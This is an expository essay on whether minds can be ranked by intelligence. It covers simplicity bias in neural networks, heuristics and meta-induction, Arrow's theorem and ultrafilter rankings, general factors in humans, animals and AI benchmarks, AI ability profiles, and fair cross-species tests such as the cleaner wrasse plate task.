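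Next, they trained a type of network designed for images on tables of data such as airline delays and advertisement clicks. They turned each row into a small picture, with one pixel for each column. The design was a poor fit because nearby columns in a table may be unrelated, whereas nearby pixels in a photograph tend to belong to the same object. The networks still predicted new rows well. Their actual error on new rows was close to a mathematical bound, calculated by adding an allowance for the solution's complexity to the error on the training data.

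Language models also favour simple patterns. A formula can generate a series of numbers, as (2 + *i*) × *i* generates 0, 3, 8, 15. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probabilities to series that needed longer formulas, and larger versions of the model showed this bias more strongly. Even untrained GPT-2 models, with random settings, were far more likely to produce repetitive strings than irregular ones.

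Goldblum and colleagues also report that GoogLeNet, a small image network, did better than a larger one called ViT on small collections of pictures and worse on a large collection. They combined the outputs of the two networks, with a penalty for departing from GoogLeNet unless the data justified it. The combination did well on both the small and large collections, which avoided having to choose between the networks.

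This evidence counts against using the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that every problem needs its own specialist. It is weaker evidence about the full range of environments, because researchers seldom publish data sets with no predictable patterns. Goldblum and colleagues also point out that standard networks do a limited amount of computation on each input, so they cannot carry out many simple algorithms. Wolpert objects that people who argue from simplicity assume a particular weighting of environments and then show that some methods do better under it. Goldblum and colleagues do test their assumption against data, but using past data to support a claim about future data is itself induction.

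### Take-the-best and regression

Psychologists have made similar arguments about human reasoning. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky judged people's heuristics, or rules of thumb, by the standards of probability and statistics, and treated departures from those standards as errors. Researchers on ecological rationality ask in which environments a heuristic predicts better or worse than methods that need more information.

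Their best-known heuristic is take-the-best, which Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein studied in 1996. It is a rule for judging which of two things has more of some quantity, such as which of two cities has more people. The user goes through a list of cues, starting with the most reliable, and stops at the first one that differs between the two. Suppose the cues are, in order, whether a city has a top football club, whether it is a regional capital and whether it has a university. City A has only the club, while city B is a capital with a university. The user picks A because of the club and ignores the other two cues.

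Linear regression uses all the cues. It gives each one a weight, calculated from past cases, and adds up the weights for each city. If the weights are 4, 2 and 1, A gets 4 and B gets 3, so regression also picks A. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, B wins by 5 to 4.

Take-the-best and regression give the same answer for every possible pair of cities if the cues are in the same order and each weight is larger than the sum of all the weights after it. The first cue that differs between two cities then gives one of them a lead that the later cues can't reverse. In this kind of environment, take-the-best needs less information than regression to reach the same answers.

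Take-the-best beats regression only in environments where estimating the weights does more harm than ignoring cues. This can happen when there are few past cases to learn from. Suppose a single cue is right 80% of the time. A person who always trusts it is also right 80% of the time. A second person looks at three past cases and does the opposite of what the cue suggests if it was wrong in at least two of them. The cue will have been wrong that often by chance about 10% of the time, which lowers the second person's average accuracy to 74%.

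With a hundred past cases, the second person would almost never be misled and would do about as well as the first. Where the cue is right only 20% of the time, the first person's accuracy drops to 20%, while the second is still right 74% of the time after three cases. Regression is flexible in the same way but has more weights to estimate. It should therefore improve relative to take-the-best as past cases accumulate, especially if the later cues together add a lot of information to the first. GoogLeNet's lead over ViT on small image datasets fits this pattern.

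### Consistency or accuracy

Judging whether people reason well with such rules requires a criterion, and many economists and psychologists have used consistency. In a standard argument for it, someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. If she starts with cocoa and pays a penny for each swap to a drink she prefers, after three swaps she has cocoa again and is threepence poorer.

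Schurz and Hertwig cite *How bad is incoherence?* (2016), in which Hal Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig question whether consistency should be a universal benchmark of rationality. Those on this side of the dispute judge reasoning by its success in the world, such as accurate predictions. Schurz and Hertwig accept that rational degrees of belief must be consistent, but they use the example of the gambler with the fair die to argue that consistency is not enough.

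A forecasting example shows how much each criterion matters for accuracy. In a town where it rains on 85% of days, Ann gives rain and dry weather a 50% chance each every morning. Bea gives rain 85% and dry weather 20%, which is inconsistent because the two figures add up to 105%. The error of each figure is the square of its distance from the truth (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't), and each forecaster's error for the day is the sum of her two errors.

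| Forecast (rain, dry) | Error if it rains | Error if it is dry | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: 50%, 50% | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 |
| Bea: 85%, 20% | 0.0625 | 1.3625 | 0.2575 |
| Bea corrected: 82.5%, 17.5% | 0.0613 | 1.3613 | 0.2563 |

Bea is inconsistent but much more accurate than Ann. Consistency would still help her, because taking 2.5 points off each of her figures reduces her error whether or not it rains. So nobody who cares about accuracy by this measure has a reason to stay inconsistent. But the correction reduces her average error by only about 0.001, while knowing the local climate makes her average error more than 0.24 lower than Ann's.

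Schurz and Hertwig want to connect degrees of belief to frequencies. On their principle, someone who knows only that an event happens on a fifth of occasions should believe to degree 0.2 that it will happen next time. They report that if people follow this principle, their beliefs move towards the true frequencies as evidence accumulates, whatever they believed at first. If Ann followed it, she would learn from the weather, which consistency alone does not require.

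Consistency may matter more in some environments than in others. Schurz and Hertwig suggest, for example, that checking for contradictions may be especially useful in legal reasoning.

### Choosing between lotteries

Weather forecasts are a simple case, since there is only one thing to predict. Schurz and Hertwig report a computer tournament by Hertwig and colleagues in which strategies chose between two lotteries whose prizes and probabilities were not given in advance. The strategies gathered information by drawing from each lottery, up to 50 times. The tournament had 6,000 choices in each of 20 environments, which differed in how the program generated prizes and probabilities.

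The "equiprobable" strategy ignores probabilities. It averages the prizes it has seen in each lottery, counting each distinct prize once, and picks the lottery with the higher average. "Sampled expected value" averages all the draws, so common prizes count for more. A strategy scores 100% if it always chooses the lottery with the higher true expected value and 0% if it never does. The scores are averages over all 20 environments.

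| Draws from each lottery | Equiprobable | Sampled expected value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93.1 | 94.0 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 94.6 | 98.3 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 93.7 | 99.3 | 5.6 |

Sampled expected value is ahead throughout, but someone who can draw only five times loses very little by ignoring probabilities. With 50 draws, the loss is six times as large. Other simple rules did worse. One, called "least-likely", scored 54.2 after five draws and 64.3 after 50.

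The equiprobable strategy does slightly worse after 50 draws than after 20. One possible reason is that more draws reveal more rare prizes, which the strategy weights as heavily as common ones. Suppose lottery A pays £10 one time in ten and £2 otherwise, while B pays £7 or £3 with equal chances. A's expected value is £2.80 and B's is £5. After five draws from A, there is a 59% chance that only the £2 prize has appeared, and the strategy then correctly chooses B. After 50 draws from each lottery, all four prizes will almost certainly have appeared. The average of A's two prizes is £6 and that of B's is £5, so the strategy wrongly chooses A.

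Sampled expected value only requires adding up what one has drawn and dividing, so the tournament doesn't quite compare a simple rule with a complicated one. The order could also reverse in some of the 20 environments, which the averages would not show. The criterion rewards choosing the higher expected value, so it suits strategies that estimate expected value. Someone who could not recover from a run of bad luck might want to judge the strategies by a different criterion.

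### Meta-induction

A heuristic that suits one environment is useful only to people who can tell they are in it, and environments change. Schurz sees this as a dilemma for ecological rationality. Part of his answer is meta-induction, a general strategy of tracking how well other methods have predicted and using that record to decide what to predict next.

The simplest version copies whichever method has the best record so far. Schurz and Hertwig call it take-the-best too, but "follow the leader" is a less confusing name. Another version, success-weighting, averages the predictions of all the methods, giving more weight to methods with better records.

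Following the leader can go badly wrong. Suppose two methods always disagree, and the follower copies the first when they are level. On day one the first is wrong, so the second takes the lead. On day two the follower copies the second, which is wrong, and the methods are level again. If this pattern continues, each method is right half of the time and the follower is never right. A weighted average of the two predictions stays near the midpoint between them and earns about half the maximum score.

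For averages of this kind there is a guarantee, which Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi set out in their textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006). Take *m* methods and *n* rounds, with scores between 0 and 1. The scoring rule must be one under which an average of several predictions never loses more than those predictions lose on average. Then, with suitable weights, the meta-inductive forecaster's average score falls short of the best method's by at most

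√(ln *m* / 2*n*).

With 10 methods and 1,000 rounds this is 0.034, and with 100,000 rounds it is 0.0034. The guarantee holds for every sequence of events, even one chosen by an opponent to cause trouble.

In every environment, success-weighting comes close to the best available method, but it does poorly where all the available methods do poorly. This guarantee is different from the one that the no-free-lunch theorems rule out. If each bowl of oatmeal is as unpredictable as a coin toss, neither success-weighting nor any method it draws on does better on average than guessing.

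The guarantee matters for comparing minds because an agent that can see a rival's predictions need never fall far behind that rival in the long run, whatever else the environment contains. But the environment must include other agents to copy, and the agent must survive its early mistakes. A forecaster can switch to a better method after a bad round, but someone who eats a poisonous mushroom may die before they can use what they learned.

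Schurz and Hertwig tested both versions on a football-forecasting competition at Monash University in Australia. The competition covered 1,514 matches over eight seasons, from 2005 to 2012, and had 1,071 human participants. The table gives the results for the two versions and the five most successful people.

| Forecaster | Share of matches predicted | Average score when predicting | Total score | Reported success |
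|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success-weighting | 100% | 0.579 | 877 | 0.579 |
| Follow the leader | 100% | 0.577 | 873 | 0.577 |
| Person 1 | 39% | 0.640 | 839 | 0.554 |
| Person 2 | 27% | 0.637 | 811 | 0.536 |
| Person 3 | 13% | 0.666 | 789 | 0.521 |
| Person 4 | 12% | 0.676 | 789 | 0.521 |
| Person 5 | 13% | 0.658 | 787 | 0.520 |

The two versions of meta-induction have the highest success but the lowest average scores when predicting. Person 4 has the highest average score, and success-weighting has the second lowest. Both versions could also use everyone else's predictions, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well an individual with the same information would have done.

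The last two columns also depend on an assumption about the matches people skipped. Person 1 predicted about 590 matches at an average of 0.640 points, or about 378 points in total, but the reported total is 839. The difference is almost exactly half a point for each of the roughly 924 matches person 1 skipped, which is about what someone would earn by picking winners with a coin toss. The other four totals fit the same rule to within rounding.

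Under Schurz and Hertwig's definition of cognitive success, an unanswered case adds nothing to success. Person 1's success would then fall from 0.554 to about 0.25 (0.640 × 0.39), and success-weighting would win by a wide margin. If each skipped match earned 0.55 points instead of 0.5, person 1 would beat success-weighting, 0.585 to 0.579.

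## Whether many scores can be combined into one ranking

If no method of reasoning is guaranteed to do best everywhere, one agent will often do better than another on some tasks and worse on the rest. Ranking agents overall then requires a rule that turns their results on different tasks into a single order.

Dominance is the least controversial rule, but it leaves many pairs unranked. If scores on different tasks were unrelated, one agent would lead the other on all ten tasks in only one pair out of 512. A weighted sum ranks every pair, but different weights can reverse the order, as they did for the two agents who tied at a weight of 0.4.

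A weighted sum also needs comparable units. Suppose A can remember 10 items and find its way home from 2 kilometres away, while B can remember 5 items and get home from 5 kilometres. If we add items to kilometres, A leads by 12 to 10. If we measure the distance in metres, B leads by 5,005 to 2,010. Multiplying avoids the problem, because B leads by the same ratio, 25 to 20, in either unit. But multiplication only makes sense on scales with a true zero, which many test scores lack. Hedden and Nebel's *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* discusses the same difficulty for other concepts that depend on several things, such as welfare, democracy and biodiversity.

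Psychologists often convert each score into its distance from the group average, measured in standard deviations. The scores then share a unit, but its size depends on who else took the test. If several excellent navigators join the group, the standard deviation of the navigation scores grows, each kilometre counts for less, and an agent that was ahead because of its navigation may fall behind.

### Arrow's theorem

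We can avoid units by recording only which agent did better on each task. Each task then works like a voter, and of any two agents, the one that wins more tasks ranks higher. This rule can fail with only three agents and three tasks.

| Task | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Memory | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| Puzzle | 60 | 30 | 90 |

A beats B on the maze and the puzzle, B beats C on the maze and the memory test, and C beats A on the memory test and the puzzle. Majority rule therefore puts A above B, B above C, and C above A, so it doesn't produce a ranking.

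In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule of this general type has some such defect. Applied to tests, his theorem is about rules that take each task's ranking of the agents and return an overall ranking. With at least three agents and a finite number of tasks, no rule meets all of these conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of task rankings.
- It puts every pair of agents in order or ties them, without cycles.
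- An agent that beats another on every task ranks above it overall (unanimity).
- The overall order of two agents depends only on how those two compare on each task, so a third agent's results make no difference (independence).
- No single task decides the overall order whatever happens on the others (no dictator).

Majority rule can produce cycles, and dominance can leave pairs unranked. Awarding points for each place violates independence. Suppose the order is A, B, C on three of five tasks and B, C, A on the other two. With two points for first place and one for second, B leads A 7 to 6. If C then drops behind A on the last two tasks, A gains two points and leads B 8 to 7, although neither A nor B performed any differently.

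The theorem does not apply to a weighted sum, which uses how far apart the scores are as well as their order. Because it uses those distances, a weighted sum needs the scores to be in comparable units.

### An election with infinitely many voters

Arrow's theorem assumes a finite number of tasks, but Legg and Hutter wanted to compare agents across infinitely many environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) uses this difference to design an election between agents. Each environment counts as a vote for whichever agent earns more total reward there, or for a tie if they earn the same.

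Alexander did not want one environment to decide the result. In any given environment, for any agent, there is another that ignores everything it observes and repeats the first agent's actions. Both earn the same reward there, so one environment cannot distinguish an intelligent agent from a fixed script.

The election needs a rule for which sets of environments are enough to win. Alexander uses an ultrafilter, which is a collection of winning sets with four properties:

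- The empty set does not win.
- If a set wins, so does any larger set that includes it.
- If two sets win, so does their overlap.
- For any set, either that set or the set of all other environments wins.

A ranks above B if the environments in which A earns more than B form a winning set. The overlap property prevents cycles. Suppose A earns more than B throughout one winning set, and B earns more than C throughout another. The overlap of the two sets is also a winning set, and A earns more than C everywhere in it, so A ranks above C. Majorities don't have this property. In the table, the maze and the puzzle form a majority, and so do the maze and the memory test, but these majorities share only the maze, which isn't a majority by itself.

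With finitely many tasks, an ultrafilter always makes one task a dictator, because the overlap of any two winning sets is also a winning set, and the overlap of all of them is a single task. With infinitely many environments, an ultrafilter can be "free", meaning that no single environment forms a winning set. Alexander relies on a 1972 result by Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann, who showed that each free ultrafilter gives a way to satisfy unanimity and independence without a dictator.

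But a free ultrafilter has no finite winning sets. If A beats B in the first trillion environments on the list and loses in all the rest, B ranks higher. Results in any finite number of environments don't affect the ranking, so nobody could discover it by testing the agents.

The choice of which infinite sets of environments decide the ranking is also arbitrary. For example, either the even-numbered environments decide it or the odd-numbered ones do. If A leads in all the even ones and B in all the odd ones, this choice alone determines which is ranked as more intelligent. The size of a lead doesn't affect the ranking, so earning 10,000 more units of reward in an environment counts the same as earning 0.00001 more.

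Mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist but that nobody can give a concrete example of one. Alexander accepts that different ultrafilters or lists of environments may rank the same agents differently. He counts this in favour of his approach, because each choice might measure a different type of intelligence. Like the measures based on universal priors, his method therefore offers many complete rankings and no reason to prefer one.

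### What is left of "smarter"

People use many words that depend on several dimensions without having a formula for combining them. Whether one patient is healthier than another depends on the heart, the lungs, mood and much else, yet the answer is often obvious. In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023) explain that such words are vague because there may be several candidate ways of combining the dimensions.

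One natural approach is to call A clearly smarter than B if A ranks higher under every acceptable way of combining their abilities. If some acceptable ways favour A and others favour B, neither is clearly smarter. For example, a school that accepts any weight on mathematics between 0.5 and 0.8 may be able to rank two pupils when a school that accepts a wider range cannot.

Philosophers disagree about whether such comparisons always form a complete ranking. Some, including Ruth Chang and Larry Temkin, argue that relations such as "at least as good as" can leave some pairs unranked, run in a circle, or both. D'Ambrosio and Hedden's model allows these possibilities but does not require them. It shows that "smarter" can be useful without a single correct formula behind it. How often the word clearly applies depends on how much the results of different tests conflict in practice.

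### How much the weights matter

Arrow's theorem covers every possible combination of task rankings, including combinations that may rarely occur. If minds that do well on one task tend to do well on the others, most ways of weighting the tasks will produce similar overall rankings.

The table shows how often two hypothetical employers would disagree about which of two random candidates is better. Both give candidates the same ten tests. In the extreme case, the first employer counts only five of the tests and the second counts only the other five. In the milder case, both count all ten, but each gives double weight to its own five. The table assumes that scores are normally distributed and that every pair of tests has the same correlation, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they agree perfectly.

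| Correlation between tests | Each counts only its own five | Each gives its own five double weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 31% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 6% |
| 0.7 | 13% | 4% |

The average correlation between people's scores on different cognitive tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024). The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed such correlations in 1904 and proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain them. Statisticians can estimate such a factor with the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between people. In humans, it typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance.

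Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites a finding that general factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95. The choice of tests therefore has little effect on who ranks high on *g*. Even at a correlation of 0.95, though, about one pair of people in ten would switch order between two sets of tests, mostly pairs with similar scores.

The correlations do not show that *g* is a single ability in the brain. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy, whereas Godfrey Thomson argued that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of many small processes. An employer who only wants to know whether the weights matter for these ten tests can ignore this dispute. It matters when someone adds a very different test, because on Thomson's account a test that uses none of the same processes need not correlate with the others.

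### Weaker correlations in animals

In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2016) concluded that recent studies of rodents and primates were consistent with general intelligence. They also wanted more evidence, especially in primates, that the statistical factor measures general intelligence.

Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues combined 555 correlations between animals' cognitive abilities in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (2020). The average correlation was 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), which they regard as relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals. This average is close to the table's 0.2 row, where employers who count different tests disagree about almost a third of pairs.

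Poor measurement could explain part of the difference between animals and humans. According to *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, researchers often use one task to represent a whole ability, and several similar studies tested fewer than 20 individuals. If half the variation in each score is noise, a true correlation of 0.37 will appear as 0.185. Better tests might therefore reveal a stronger general factor in animals, but on present evidence there is less reason to ignore the choice of weights for them than for humans.

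### AI models and their release dates

AI models' scores agree more closely. Epoch AI compared how models ranked on 15 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. In a group of children aged 4 to 14, height correlates with vocabulary because older children are taller and know more words. Similarly, Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Its correlations also come from small samples, with as few as five models in common for some pairs of benchmarks.

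Krakauer collected scores for 39 AI models released from 2019 to 2025, 19 of which had results on all five of his main benchmarks. One general factor explained 90% of the variance among those 19. When he subtracted the average improvement over time on each benchmark, a general factor still explained 77% of the remaining variance, so the general factor in AI models is not just a result of progress over time. Ilić and Gignac had found that a general factor explained about 66% of the variance among 591 models.

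Krakauer thinks this factor has weakened as models have specialised. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. He notes that four models are too few to confirm the change. Scores near the maximum may also have contributed to the drop, because they leave few real differences between models to correlate.

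He also removes the general factor from the five main benchmarks and takes the average remaining correlation, −0.24, as evidence of specialisation. But with five benchmarks, removing the factor would produce an average of about −0.25 anyway. The benchmarks have nearly equal weight in the factor, so each model's remaining scores add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above its own level on one benchmark has to be below it on others. The individual correlations are better evidence for his view, because mathematics and advanced science still correlate positively (0.59), as do school arithmetic and coding (0.53).

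Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses a wider range of benchmarks. The first factor accounts for about half of the variance. Models score high on a second, barely significant factor if they are good at operating computers but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. This factor is called "Claudiness" because several of Anthropic's Claude models score highest on it, while GPT-5 scores lowest.

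Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability makes models better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Both worlds would produce much the same benchmark scores. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

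Whether or not cognitive success depends on environment and criteria, the weights given to each score matter little when comparing most general-purpose models on the usual benchmarks. But if it does depend on them, there is less reason to expect the same ranking to hold on a task that developers have ignored, or for a model built to do one thing.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a method for placing AI models on a single capability scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on its similar index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, despite being very capable in its own field. The size of a gap between scores is also hard to interpret. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum post, compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 is not necessarily the same improvement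 as a rise from 115 to 130.

### Why one population's factor may not fit another

Even if one factor explained all the differences in test scores among people, and one factor explained all the differences among machines, this would not show whether people or machines were more intelligent, because each factor would measure only how far an individual is above or below the average of its own population.

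| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50 + 10*a* | 50 + 10*a* |
| Machines | 70 + 10*a* | 30 + 10*a* |

Within each population, the two tests correlate perfectly, so all positive weights rank its members in the same order. But the average machine scores 20 points higher than the average person on the first test and 20 points lower on the second, so which of them ranks higher depends on the weights.

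Comparing two populations on a common ability requires measurement invariance, which means that individuals with the same ability have the same expected score, whichever population they belong to. An English vocabulary test might rank French children sensibly by how much English they know. But a low French average would not show that French children have small vocabularies, because a French child would score far lower than an English child with an equally large vocabulary.

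Researchers can look for such problems by matching people and machines by total score and comparing their answers to each question. If the matched machines do much better on arithmetic and much worse on spatial puzzles, the same total means something different for machines than for people.

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that *g* describes a sample of a population and does not measure how general any one agent is. Standard statistical estimates of ability also depend on the population that supplied the data, so estimates from different populations are not properly comparable, even on the same tests.

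The same problem arises when comparing animal species. Researchers have reported general factors in mice, dogs and some birds, but *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* points out that different mechanisms may be responsible. Animals may rely more on learning by association, and humans more on explicit rules.

*A Modular Mind?* (Amici, Barney and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes differences within a species from differences between species. One study it describes found that long-tailed macaques and olive baboons differed in particular areas of cognition, and that a general factor could not explain these differences. The two species could differ in this way even if, within each species, the same individuals did well on many tasks.

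### Profiles instead of a single number

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, describe a way to measure an AI model's abilities without comparing it with other models. They rate what each question demands, then find the level of demand the model can handle.

One method uses 18 scales to rate what a question demands, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven are for cognitive abilities such as attention and logical reasoning, and five are for areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long it takes. Time has its own scale because a long list of easy sums is hard to get completely right, even though each sum needs little mathematical ability. A question about where someone will look for a marble that was moved while she was away may rate 4 for understanding other minds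 and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Each level has a written description and three sample questions. The language model GPT-4o used these to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample and reached a consensus. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with this consensus at 0.75 to 0.94 across the scales, averaging 0.86.

Zhou and colleagues measure a model's ability on one scale by plotting its success rate at each level of demand. At each level, they include only questions on which no other demand is higher, so that the chosen demand is probably what makes them hard. They then fit an S-shaped curve and define the model's ability as the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. Its profile is this score and its scores on the other 17 scales.

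The model answered 62% of the natural-science questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest ones would lower its score below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level would be the same. Testing more models would not change its ability, whereas a general factor can change whenever a new model is added to the sample.

Of the 15 models tested, one often scored higher than another on some abilities and lower on others. Very large models were strong on knowledge, while models trained to reason step by step improved most clearly on quantitative and logical reasoning, identifying relevant information and understanding other minds. The result for understanding other minds is uncertain because only about 300 questions tested it.

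Ability profiles can show which model suits a task without ranking the models overall. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a question that requires 0, 4, 1 and 0, because it falls short on the second ability. A model with abilities of 1, 5, 2 and 1 will probably succeed, although it is weaker than the first model on the third and fourth abilities.

To test the scales, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict, from a question's ratings, whether a particular model would answer it correctly. They measured how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The program's average score, weighted towards the more capable models, was 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks.

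A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but only 0.79 on new ones. The ratings therefore capture something that carries over to other tasks. However, the program that used the ratings learned from a model's results on thousands of rated questions, so its success supports the scales more than it supports the 18-number profiles.

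*Scales++* (2025) later used similar ratings to select smaller sets of test questions. The scales still depend on what their designers chose to include, and the first version covers only text. They also assume that tasks the rubric rates as more demanding are harder for the agent, which researchers can check for each kind of agent. If an agent does no worse on tasks at higher levels of a scale, its result on that scale is little evidence of its ability.

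## Whether a test can be fair to different species

Comparing a fish's scores with a monkey's assumes that each score reflects what the animal can do. Guppies show how easily this assumption can fail. In one experiment, they told numbers apart remarkably well while foraging. *Experimental setting affects the performance* reports that when researchers gave guppies the same problem with dots on a computer screen, most could not even learn to tell two dots from three.

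An animal that fails a test may lack the ability being tested, but it may also have missed the difference between the options or not been hungry enough to try. Its training may have taught it something else, or it may have grown up without experiences that the test requires.

### Bitterman's remedy and Macphail's null hypothesis

In the 1960s, the psychologist M. E. Bitterman encountered this problem in research on reversal learning. An animal learns which of two doors has food behind it, and then the experimenter repeatedly switches the food from one door to the other. Many animals relearn faster as the switches continue. According to *The Ephemeral Reward Task* (Zentall, Case and colleagues, 2018), apes tend to improve more than monkeys, monkeys more than rats, and rats more than pigeons. Fish did not improve.

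Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, quote Bitterman's suspicion that the test conditions might explain a fish's poor performance. The task might demand too much of the fish's senses or movements, or the fish might be less hungry than the other animals or like the reward less. Bitterman called such factors contextual variables.

It is hard to say what would count as equal test conditions for different species. A day without food, for example, affects a rat much more than a goldfish. Bitterman's remedy was to vary each condition systematically. An experimenter can test fish at several levels of hunger, from slight to severe. If the fish do not improve at any level, hunger does not explain the failure, even though nobody knows which level matches the rats'. If they do as well as the rats at some level, the original ranking came from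 the test conditions.

This remedy deals with one variable at a time, and nobody has a complete list of variables. In 1985, the psychologist Euan Macphail responded with the null hypothesis that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence, either in kind or in amount. Researchers would keep this hypothesis until the evidence forced them to give it up. On this view, contextual variables could account for every reported difference. He made an exception for humans because he thought that only they had a specialised device for language (Colombo, Scarf and Zentall, 2021, *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*).

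Pigeons provide some of the best evidence for his view. In a matching task, an animal sees a sample, such as a circle, and then has to choose whichever of two options matches it. If it has learned a general rule, it should also succeed with colours or shapes it has never seen. Chimpanzees and monkeys succeeded, but pigeons in early studies mostly failed or gave unclear results.

Colombo and Scarf describe two changes that helped pigeons match new items. In one study, pigeons that had to peck the sample ten or twenty times before the options appeared could match new items, while those that pecked it once or not at all could not. In another, twenty pecks were enough for pigeons trained with three items but not for those trained with two. Two items produce only four arrangements of sample and options, which a pigeon can memorise, whereas three produce twelve. With both changes, the pigeons did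 as well as monkeys, and both species failed on the same pair of new shapes.

Colombo and Scarf conclude that non-human vertebrates differ in how carefully experimenters have to arrange the conditions, but not in kind. This gives up half of Macphail's hypothesis. The monkeys had found the rule after one response to the sample and two training items. An animal that needs less help has an advantage outside the laboratory, where no experimenter makes it study the sample.

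Most of Macphail's commentators were hostile, and one pair called his hypothesis "the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition". A more specific complaint is that no evidence could refute it. In *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, Thomas Zentall finds the hypothesis less implausible than it seems, but he grants that it may be irrefutable because researchers may never be sure that the conditions suit a species. The same uncertainty makes it hard to show that two species are equal, since a test that is too easy, or that one species can pass by a shortcut, may hide a real difference.

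Some differences between species are hard to explain by motivation. *Arthropod Intelligence?* mentions that non-human primates, unlike pigeons, learn to sort pictures faster when they can do it by attending to a single feature. A pigeon that was not hungry or disliked the apparatus would be slow at every kind of sorting, so this would not explain why pigeons don't learn single-feature sorting faster than other kinds. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, also argue from recent research on birds that species differ in intelligence.

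Large samples can also reveal patterns that accidents of procedure at particular zoos would be unlikely to produce. *The evolution of primate short-term memory* (2022) reports a memory test of 421 primates from 41 species, in which the animals had to wait before responding. Performance depended more on a species' place in the family tree than on its ecology or social life. But close relatives also have similar eyes, hands and temperaments, so this pattern does not rule out every contextual variable.

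### Cleaner wrasse and the two plates

The bluestreak cleaner wrasse is a small reef fish that eats parasites and mucus off larger fish, its "clients". It interacts with clients more than 2,000 times a day. Some clients live nearby and have to wait, while others are visitors that may swim off to another cleaner. A wrasse that serves the visitor first can often feed on both.

Salwiczek, Prétôt and colleagues (2012), in *Adult Cleaner Wrasse Outperform Capuchin Monkeys, Chimpanzees and Orang-utans*, turned this into a laboratory task. An animal chose between two plates that looked different but held the same food. If it ate from the "permanent" plate first, the experimenter took the other one away. If it ate from the "ephemeral" plate first, it could eat from both. Each animal had up to 100 trials, in sessions of ten. For animals that learned the task, the experimenters then swapped the roles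 of the plates and ran up to 100 more trials. Primates that failed the first stage received extra training under altered conditions, and those that then succeeded also went on to the reversal.

| Animals | Learned the task within 100 trials | Learned the reversal within 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Adult wrasse | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Juvenile wrasse | 1 of 7 | 0 of 1 |
| Chimpanzees | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
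| Orang-utans | 0 of 4 | 1 of 3, after extra training |
| Capuchin monkeys | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8, after extra training |

The samples are small, so luck could have affected the results. An animal passed if it chose the ephemeral plate first in at least nine of the ten trials in one session, eight in each of two consecutive sessions, or seven in each of three consecutive sessions. An animal choosing at random would meet one of these conditions within ten sessions about 14% of the time. Luck could therefore explain the success of the one juvenile, and perhaps of the two chimpanzees, but not of all six adult wrasse.

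Salwiczek and colleagues think that experience probably explains much of the adults' success. In the wild, adult wrasse have to choose between a visitor and a resident more than twice an hour, while juveniles meet far fewer visitors. A related cleaner that roams the reef, and so has less need to distinguish visitors from residents, also seemed to find the task hard. One of the two fish tested failed to learn it in 200 trials, and the other learned it but failed the reversal. The adult wrasse may also have treated the departing plate as a lost client, which would make the mistake more unpleasant for them than for a monkey.

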